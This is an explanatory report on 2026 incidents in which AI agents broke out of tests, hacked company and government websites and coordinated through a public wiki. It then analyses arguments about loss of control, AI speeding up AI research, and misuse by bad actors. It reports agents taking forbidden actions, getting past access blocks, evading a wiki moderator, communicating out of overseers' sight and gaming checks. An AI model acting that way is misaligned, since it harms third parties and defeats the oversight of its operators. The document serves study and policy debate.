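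This explanation fits Anthropic's cases best, since someone checking the connection before the tests could have closed it. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, where the flaw was unknown and so could not have been patched. Prevention would have depended on other barriers and on staff acting on warnings, but OpenAI's staff received warnings and let the tests continue or resume. The NCSC published its practical advice on deploying agents only in August, after the incidents, although the general principles behind it are much older. AISI described its own risky settings as common practice among people who test frontier models. If government experts had not applied the existing good practice, it was probably less established than the minister's wording implies.

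Narayan also admitted that the models had been operating "without sufficiently robust controls to contain them", and said that stronger security would be needed as models improved. This is compatible with his claim that known measures would have worked, but makes it less reassuring, because measures that would have stopped the agents of July 2026 may not stop later ones. In the same statement, he announced new money for a government team to respond to incidents involving agents.

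The minister said that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards, and concluded that the risk is not confined to organisations with weak defences. But Anthropic reported that its models got in through weaknesses such as weak passwords and services that required no password. Either the standards allow such weaknesses, or the minister's statement was too broad.

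### Agents on public and government websites

Three days before the statement, researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Willison (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents had apparently been taking a test of web research. They spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to help each other with the answers. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, a wiki moderator found the messages in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself, which one expert regarded as attempted hacking. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it. The company then acknowledged that the industry had no clear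 standard for reporting misalignment.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on an Australian government website for health statistics. It opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. He said that OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, that the government's own systems had failed to detect it, and that three other government sites might be affected, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). OpenAI said that it had found no sign of access to patient records, and that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. An investigation continues.

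The Australian breach only partly fits the British government's account. OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers", which suggests training or testing rather than a customer's request. But the agent was doing research, which gives testers no obvious reason to lower safeguards against hacking. OpenAI also could not have sealed the agent off from the internet, because the agent needed the web to do its job. Developers of such agents have to rely on monitoring and on the agent respecting a refusal. Narayan made his statement three days before OpenAI notified Australia, so he may not have known about the case.

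Much less is known about the North American attempts. At the end of September, the AI research firm Transluce published evidence that agents had twice tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada. The attempts were rudimentary, and the Canadian government confirmed that they had compromised no systems, according to The News International's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hacks* (2026). *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents also attacked the US Department of Education's site, apparently while looking for public data. The agents used SQL injection, an old and well-known way of attacking the database behind a website.

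Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes evidence pointing to Google and OpenAI agents, but the researchers could not say confidently who was responsible. Without knowing who ran the agents, nobody can check whether they were being tested or whether anyone had lowered their safeguards. The failure of these attacks suggests that ordinary website security still stops some of them.

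One case seems to fall entirely outside the government's account. In August, a man in Melbourne described asking his personal AI assistant to get him priority in booking gym classes, and the assistant exploited weaknesses in the booking system to do it. The stakes were trivial, but he was an ordinary customer making an ordinary request. CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) reports the case, apparently relying largely on the man's own description.

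### Which parts of control failed

People mostly failed to know what the agents were doing. When they did find out, they could usually stop them.

| Case | Knowing | Correcting | Stopping | Undoing | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Staff saw warnings and misjudged them | Early fixes failed within days | Possible throughout, but late | Partial | Misalignment and a security lapse |
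| Anthropic's three incidents | Nobody noticed for up to three months | One model stopped by itself | No sign of resistance | Partial | Mainly a security lapse |
| AISI | Nobody noticed for up to three days | Staff went straight to stopping | Within about an hour | Largely successful | Misalignment in a loosely controlled test |
| Australia | The government did not notice | No known attempt | No known attempt | Still under investigation | Probably misalignment, with poor monitoring |
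| United States and Canada | Outside researchers noticed | Unknown | The websites held | Nothing known to undo | Too little to say |

The same incident can involve both a security lapse and misalignment. An open internet connection explains how an agent reached a real company, while the agent's aims and training help explain why it attacked one. The clearest evidence of misalignment comes from runs in which an agent recognised in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, as happened at Hugging Face and in Opus 4.7's four runs. In the Australian case, the agent should have recognised from the repeated access blocks that its actions were out of bounds, but less has been published about its reasoning.

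None of the incidents was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the operators could end the activity without enormous cost. The Hugging Face incident comes closest to an early form of it. The agents shared what they learned, so ending one run did not end the effort, and they found a new way out soon after OpenAI closed the old one. OpenAI arguably lost the ability to direct its models reliably for several days, which would count as loss of control under the European Union's broader definition. However, Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the runs had simply ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Agents determined to escape human control would presumably have tried to keep themselves running.

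The wiki agents worked around the moderator who was trying to stop them by making backups of the pages that the moderator was deleting. They were not resisting their operators, because the moderator had no authority over them and could not switch them off. But the incident suggests that an agent can treat human intervention as just another obstacle to finishing its task, even if it has no wish to survive or gain power.

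Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents were too few to prove a trend. Later evidence about OpenAI's models points the other way. In an evaluation published on 28 September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, in simulations where it could tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra did so without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

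## The argument that loss of control could be catastrophic

The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 did no catastrophic harm. People who fear a catastrophe are making a claim about later, more capable systems. Their reasoning comes in many versions, but most rely on five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to resist or escape human control.
2. Some of them will act against their developers' intentions.
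3. Oversight and safety methods will not keep pace.
4. Such systems will have, or will gain, the means to do very large harm.
5. People will not be able to reverse it.

Someone who finds all five premises merely plausible should accept that a catastrophe could happen. To predict one, they would have to make the much stronger claim that all five are likely to be true together. The premises describe active loss of control. Even if premise 2 were false, people could still lose control passively, by handing decisions over to AI.

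### Premise 1: AI systems will become able to resist or escape control

A system that escaped would probably need to copy itself onto computers its operators did not control. AISI tests this ability with simplified exercises. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Real networks are harder than these exercises, although the agents that reached Hugging Face did get through real defences.

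The system would also have to carry out long tasks without help. The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success to task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

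In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth in a year. If the trend held until November 2027, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which would mean sevenfold growth in a year.

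Critics think people read too much into these figures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks come from software engineering, yet people who share the chart often suggest that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI ability in equal units, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can say that AI in general is improving exponentially. A 50% success rate is also low for work with several stages, because a model would complete five such tasks in a row only about 3% of the time.

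METR's tests show uneven progress. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These criticisms weaken forecasts of general intelligence more than they weaken premise 1. An attempt to leave a sandbox or steal a password either works or fails, and a computer can check which, so current training methods suit these skills well. An escaping system also wouldn't need to succeed every time if many copies could try and nobody noticed the failures. But staying hidden for months while people searched for it would take much more judgement, and there is little evidence that models could do that.

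### Premise 2: Some systems will act against their developers' intentions

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence for this premise, because some agents recognised an action as out of bounds and took it anyway. Similar behaviour has appeared in experiments where AI systems try to improve AI systems. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes how an agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, got round a check meant to catch made-up output. Another system, AIDE², produced speed-ups that were not real. Both systems scored well in ways their designers had not wanted.

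Sceptics answer that cheating on a test is very different from trying to escape human control. AISI found no evidence that models released up to October 2025 had spontaneously tried to self-replicate or deliberately underperform on tests, although some could underperform when told to. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to fix misbehaviour, because few customers would want an assistant that breaks into other people's computers.

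But a system can resist control without wanting freedom, as the wiki agents showed when they worked around a moderator. AI researchers call the underlying pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, such as obtaining more computing power or staying switched on long enough to finish the task.

Commercial pressure may not solve the problem either. When developers train a model to stop misbehaving, they reward it equally for stopping and for learning to hide the behaviour, and they can't tell from good conduct in tests which it has done. Even a low failure rate could matter at scale. If one run in 100,000 went seriously wrong, a company with ten million runs a day would have 100 serious failures daily.

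The weak form of premise 2 is already true, because some systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions. The argument for catastrophe requires systems that do so persistently and in ways that conflict with human control, and nobody has yet observed such a system outside an experiment.

### Premise 3: Oversight and safety methods will not keep pace

AISI's directors put a cautious version of this premise to the Prime Minister in their letter of 29 November 2026. Self (2026) quotes the main passages in *Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said they "remain highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could on the current course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety methods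 would still be good enough for much more powerful models. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

Burnham read MPs a passage in which the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without people. He went further than the passage when he added, as Byrne's transcript shows, that this prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months".

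The directors say evidence is lacking that safety techniques will work, which is different from having evidence that they will fail. But regulators usually expect the maker of a technology that could do great harm to show that it is safe, as they do with medicines and nuclear reactors. By that standard, the directors' sentence is a serious criticism. In December, AISI added in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder for people to oversee.

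Safety methods are also improving, sometimes quickly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards. But those safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, not loss of control, and AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. AI could also speed up safety research, in which case safety and capabilities would both advance faster.

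Whether safety research would keep up depends on which kinds of work AI speeds up most. A computer can check whether a model solved a coding problem, but it can't easily check whether the model would behave as well if it thought nobody was watching. Turing Post asks what changes when the systems that check an AI's work are also AI. Researchers would then have to trust the checker, which is much the same problem as trusting the original system. If AI development accelerated sharply, they would have less time to solve it.

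### How recursive self-improvement would work

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links Good's argument to the current debate.

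Ordinary improvement is not recursive. A coding agent that fixes more bugs after retraining has only become better at its job. The improvement becomes recursive if the agent also gets better at making the next improvement. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 found that quite different research projects follow the same cycle:

1. An AI system proposes a change, for example to a model's training data or an agent's code.
2. It makes the change and runs an experiment.
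3. A test measures whether the new version is better.
4. The system keeps the versions that pass.
5. The next round starts from those versions.

In July 2026, the start-up Weco announced that one AI agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the rewritten agent outperformed a version human engineers had refined for two years. Weco claims to have reached only the first of three levels of self-improvement. In projects like this, people still choose the goal, the test and the budget.

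AISI's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of labour inside AI companies. Agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the research priorities and judge the results. AISI notes that many people reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention, and no company has announced one. As AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A misaligned model could then pass its faults on to its successor, and fewer people would be able to notice.

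### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

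The 26% estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is not an independent measurement. It is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the job would take 74% as long, making research only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it does not lead.

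Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the speed directly. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. It estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

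That headline figure depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions, which Byrne raised with Burnham, prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached its 80%.

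Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

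Employees' reports of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering it.

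### What could slow the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and producing ideas faster does not by itself increase the supply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study, estimates the effect of this constraint. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the training methods. If the two contributed equally to past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

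Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for other proportions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She raises her guess for the present boost to about tenfold because easy discoveries run out first. The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same equal split implies only about a threefold boost, before any allowance for harder discoveries.

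In this model, AI is already helping researchers a great deal, but limited computing power offsets much of the benefit. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10% improvement led to a further 5%, that to a further 2.5%, and so on, the gains would add up to about 20%. If each gain led to a larger one, progress would speed up until something else limited it.

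Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic results rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, though he says a shortage could still prevent one later. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he did before, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed, and writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR did find no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But that extrapolation holds only if each gain keeps producing the next, which Davidson leaves open.

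The need for human judgement may be a tighter limit than computing power. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio expects an unsupervised loop to fail in the same way, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. That fits METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

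People could also slow the loop on purpose, for instance by requiring a person to approve each new training run. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its rivals.

### Premise 4: Such systems will have the means to do very large harm

Software can do physical harm only through machines and people. A system might disable the computers that run a power grid, help someone to make a weapon, or use money and persuasion to get people to act for it. Some people already give agents this sort of access, and AISI found that they increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. In its primer, AISI adds that automated research could lead sooner to the abilities needed for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

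Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. In this comparison, he explains why such a system would be dangerous but assumes that someone can build one.

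Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give sceptics their best argument against this premise in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulators. On this view, AI systems gain influence slowly, and people have many chances to withhold it. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

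This objection is strong against any scenario in which AI gains power because organisations adopt it, but weaker against one in which AI breaks in, as agents did when they ran code on Hugging Face's machines without permission. Many essential services already depend on computers that attackers can reach.

Even so, a system would need much more to kill most of humanity than to cause a national emergency. It might need a biological weapon, or machines that could keep it running without human workers. The evidence that AI could obtain these without human help is far weaker than the evidence that it can hack. The case for premise 4 is therefore reasonable if "very large harm" means a national emergency, but still speculative if it means extinction.

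### Premise 5: People will not be able to reverse it

People might struggle to get rid of an AI system that had caused a catastrophe if copies survived elsewhere or essential services depended on it. A pathogen may also be impossible to contain once it has spread. Browne says that before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that it was extremely unlikely to set the atmosphere alight, but that AI scientists can offer no comparable reassurance about superintelligence.

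The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which gives people some important advantages. An escaped copy would need somewhere to run, and the owners of that hardware could cut the power. Smaller failures might also give warning before a large one. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all looked for weaknesses in their testing, and ministers paid more attention.

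Cutting the power only works if people know which machines to switch off and act in time. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents well before the attack on Hugging Face, but they misjudged the warnings. The AISI directors' concern that clear evidence may arrive late also applies here. A government that shut down data centres would interrupt ordinary services, and other countries might refuse to do the same. As models become cheaper to run, an escaped copy would need less equipment.

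Premise 5 depends more than the others on preparation. Backups, manual alternatives and a rehearsed shutdown plan would make a loss of control easier to reverse, and governments can arrange these without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

### Estimates of the probability of extinction

Several people who have worked at leading AI companies have estimated the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk of extinction much lower, at below 0.01%.

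These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hinton gave a time limit and spoke of extinction, while Amodei's phrase could cover many disasters that people would survive. Even one person's estimates can vary widely depending on the outcome. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano gave best guesses of 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly damaging its future in that period.

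The time period matters just as much for British risk planning. Hinton did not say that his 10% to 20% risk was spread evenly over 30 years, and few people who worry about superintelligence would expect it to be. If it were, the chance in any five-year period would be roughly 2% to 4%, which would put extinction in the middle band of the National Risk Register's likelihood scale, with the highest possible impact score.

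Estimates like these show that some people with inside knowledge of the technology consider the danger far from negligible. They cannot show how often such disasters happen, because none has happened, and forecasters have no track record on this question. Lab staff are also not a neutral sample. Some may have joined or left a company because of their views on the risk, and talk of AI's enormous power can help a company attract investors. In a 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones acknowledged the suspicion of "marketing hype" but thought governments should step in either way.

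Turing Post objects to a claimed extinction risk of more than 10%, arguing that readers need to know how anyone arrived at it and what evidence would change it. Giving each of the five premises a probability would help show both. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all five at 33%. At 50% each, the result would be 3%, so moderate differences over each premise produce a tenfold difference in the answer. The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, including passive loss of control. But it makes the disagreement easier to examine. For example, better results on open-ended tasks would be a reason to raise the figure for premise 1, and a safety technique that kept working on much more capable models would be a reason to lower the figure for premise 3.

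## What misuse by bad actors means

Misuse occurs when a person or group intends to cause harm and an AI system contributes to that harm. If any of these elements is missing, the event is not misuse, even if the damage is identical. Because a person supplies the intention, the system may work exactly as designed. Anyone who argues that people could lose control of AI, by contrast, has to explain why a system would act against its developers' intentions.

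### Carelessness, lawful use and the limits of the definition

British officials have not always limited "misuse" to malicious acts. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", but it uses the heading "Insecure use and misuse" for data leaks, biased systems and bad decisions based on information a model made up, none of which requires ill will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "malicious use", which Inside Privacy, a law firm's website, summarises as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm. The report puts malfunctions and wider social effects, such as job losses, in separate categories.

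A council officer who pastes residents' medical records into a public chatbot may do real damage without meaning to. The man in Melbourne whose assistant hacked a gym's booking system only wanted a place in a class. Better training and products would help in both cases, and a police investigation probably wouldn't. Recklessness is harder to classify. Someone who releases a self-spreading program to see how far it gets may not want to hurt anybody. A strict definition that requires intent to harm would then exclude them, but a government would be unwise to leave them out of its plans.

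Many lawful uses of AI also have critics. An employer may replace its illustrators with an image generator, or a political party may have a chatbot write its leaflets. Calling these misuse would turn a political disagreement into an accusation. Misuse is hardest to identify when AI is used to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but adds that researchers disagree about how to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) offers a more practical test, describing covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. By that test, a foreign government can make even an unwelcome argument to British voters under its own name, but it can't pose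 as a British think tank to do so.

The AI system must also contribute something to the harm, even if the harm might have happened anyway. A fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it correct the spelling in a scam email, but not by asking it for a dinner recipe.

### The actors and what they lack

British officials mostly worry about hostile states, organised criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. These actors differ in their aims and in what they lack, and AI helps each of them most when it provides what is missing.

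Hostile states already have more of what an attack requires than other bad actors do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. He named Russia, China and Iran. Such states already have skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets them do more, faster. They may also gain the most from AI in advanced cyber operations. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states had the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in these operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. The risk of retaliation by other countries does give states a reason for restraint.

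Organised criminals want money, so they have little reason to cause a disaster that would ruin the people they steal from. In January 2024 the NCSC placed them in the middle of three classes of attacker, as skilled but short of some resources. Much of their work is labour-intensive, such as writing to thousands of potential victims and corresponding with those who reply. AI can do this cheaply in almost any language. In an assessment covering the period to 2025, UK government officials expected most criminals to adopt AI at about the same rate as everyone else, with a few innovative groups ahead.

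Terrorists are more likely to want mass casualties, but usually have less technical skill. The same officials thought AI could help them with propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and planning. They considered it almost certain that the need for physical supplies would still hold back sophisticated attacks until 2025, a date that has now passed.

A lone individual has no expert colleagues who might correct their mistakes, talk them out of an attack or report them. AI could provide the expert help without dissuading or reporting them. Lone individuals start with so little that modest help could let them attempt something quite new to them, though most would still fail.

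These categories overlap because attackers can buy capabilities they lack. Companies sell hacking services to states. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An official who knows only that an attacker is a novice may therefore underestimate what the attacker can do.

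### Uplift and the right comparison

Uplift is the ability to cause harm that AI gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide. The comparison matters because models learn from text that people can often read for themselves. If a chatbot explains a confidence trick that a search engine would have found in a minute, the uplift is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. But a model could provide a lot of uplift without revealing anything secret, by spotting the mistake in an attacker's procedure.

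Researchers can measure uplift much as they would test a drug, by comparing two groups. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes plans to set cyber security tasks for people with little expertise, giving some of them access to AI models and others only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. In similar studies of crime, experts would write the criteria for grading those results.

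The baseline also changes over time, because an attacker without this year's model can still use last year's. A developer that compares each new model with its rivals' existing ones might honestly find little uplift every time, even as the total uplift since 2022 grows large. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one more release makes things worse, but a government that wants to know how much more dangerous attackers have become needs to compare them with attackers who have no AI at all.

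The danger depends on more than uplift. Expected harm per year is the number of people with a motive, multiplied by the share who try, their chance of success, and the harm per success. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example, per year | Online fraud | Sabotage of a water company |
|---|---|---|
| People with the motive | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Share who try | 10% | 10% |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 10 |
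| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 1.1% |
| Harm per success | £10,000 | £100 million |
| Expected harm without AI | £20 million | £1 million |
| Expected harm with AI | £30 million | £11 million |
| Extra expected harm | £10 million | £10 million |

AI makes the fraudsters 50% more successful and the saboteurs eleven times as successful, yet the extra expected harm is the same. There would be 1,000 more fraud victims every year, and officials could count them. Successful sabotage would happen about once in nine years instead of once in a century, so in most years officials would see none and might conclude that AI had made no difference.

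The defences differ too. If banks stopped a third of the 3,000 successful frauds by delaying suspicious payments, losses would fall back to their level before AI. Stopping a third of the successful sabotage would still leave expected harm at more than seven times its old level, and defenders would have to stop about nine in ten successful attacks to get it back to £1 million. So measures that work fairly well against many fraudsters are not enough against the saboteurs. The police would need to find particular people, and the water company would need to harden its systems and practise running them by hand.

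The result depends heavily on the figures that are hardest to know. If successful sabotage cost £10 billion instead of £100 million, the extra expected harm would be £1 billion a year, although a typical year would look no different. AI might also lead more people to try. If the share of would-be fraudsters who tried doubled to 20%, losses with AI would reach £60 million, three times the original figure. An uplift study that assigns people a task cannot detect this effect, because the researchers decide who tries.

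### How safeguards work, and what open weights remove

Developers combine several kinds of safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters over requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and ban accounts. They can also limit a model to vetted users or leave dangerous material out of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that combining safeguards makes models harder to exploit, but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

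Misuse is hard to identify because it depends on intent, and a model receives only text. A question about how embezzlers get past auditors could come from an embezzler or an auditor. The AI Security Institute's tests of whether models help with crime include both openly harmful requests and "dual use" ones like this. A developer that blocked every such question would frustrate many honest users to stop a few criminals, some of whom would find the answer elsewhere.

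Refusals sometimes work. ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages, so a refusal from one may send them to another. Bans have a similar weakness, because the person behind a banned account can open another or change supplier. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

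Publishing a model's weights removes most of these layers, because the developer applies filters, monitoring and bans on its own computers, and further training can remove the refusals. Leaving material out of the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is emerging as an effective way to make it harder to generate sexual images of people without their consent. An agent with web access might still look up the missing material.

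Open release also deprives investigators of evidence, since no company can see what people ask a private copy. UK government officials noted in their assessment of the period to 2025 that open-source models had mostly lagged behind the leading commercial ones. While that lag lasts, defenders have some time to prepare for abilities that first appear in closed models.

### Are influence campaigns an extreme risk?

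Most misuse is not extreme, even when it is common and cruel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which 15% of UK adults said they had seen deepfake pornography, and a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Such misuse can badly hurt its victims, but it does not endanger the country as a whole. A weapon that killed millions would clearly be extreme. Influence campaigns are harder to classify because no single message does much damage, but a campaign that decided a national election could harm everyone in the country.

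OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

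The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they described posing as a Peruvian education authority and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After Polish media picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. Although this effect was modest, OpenAI considered the influence operation the widest-reaching it had yet found, because it drew a public response from a political figure.

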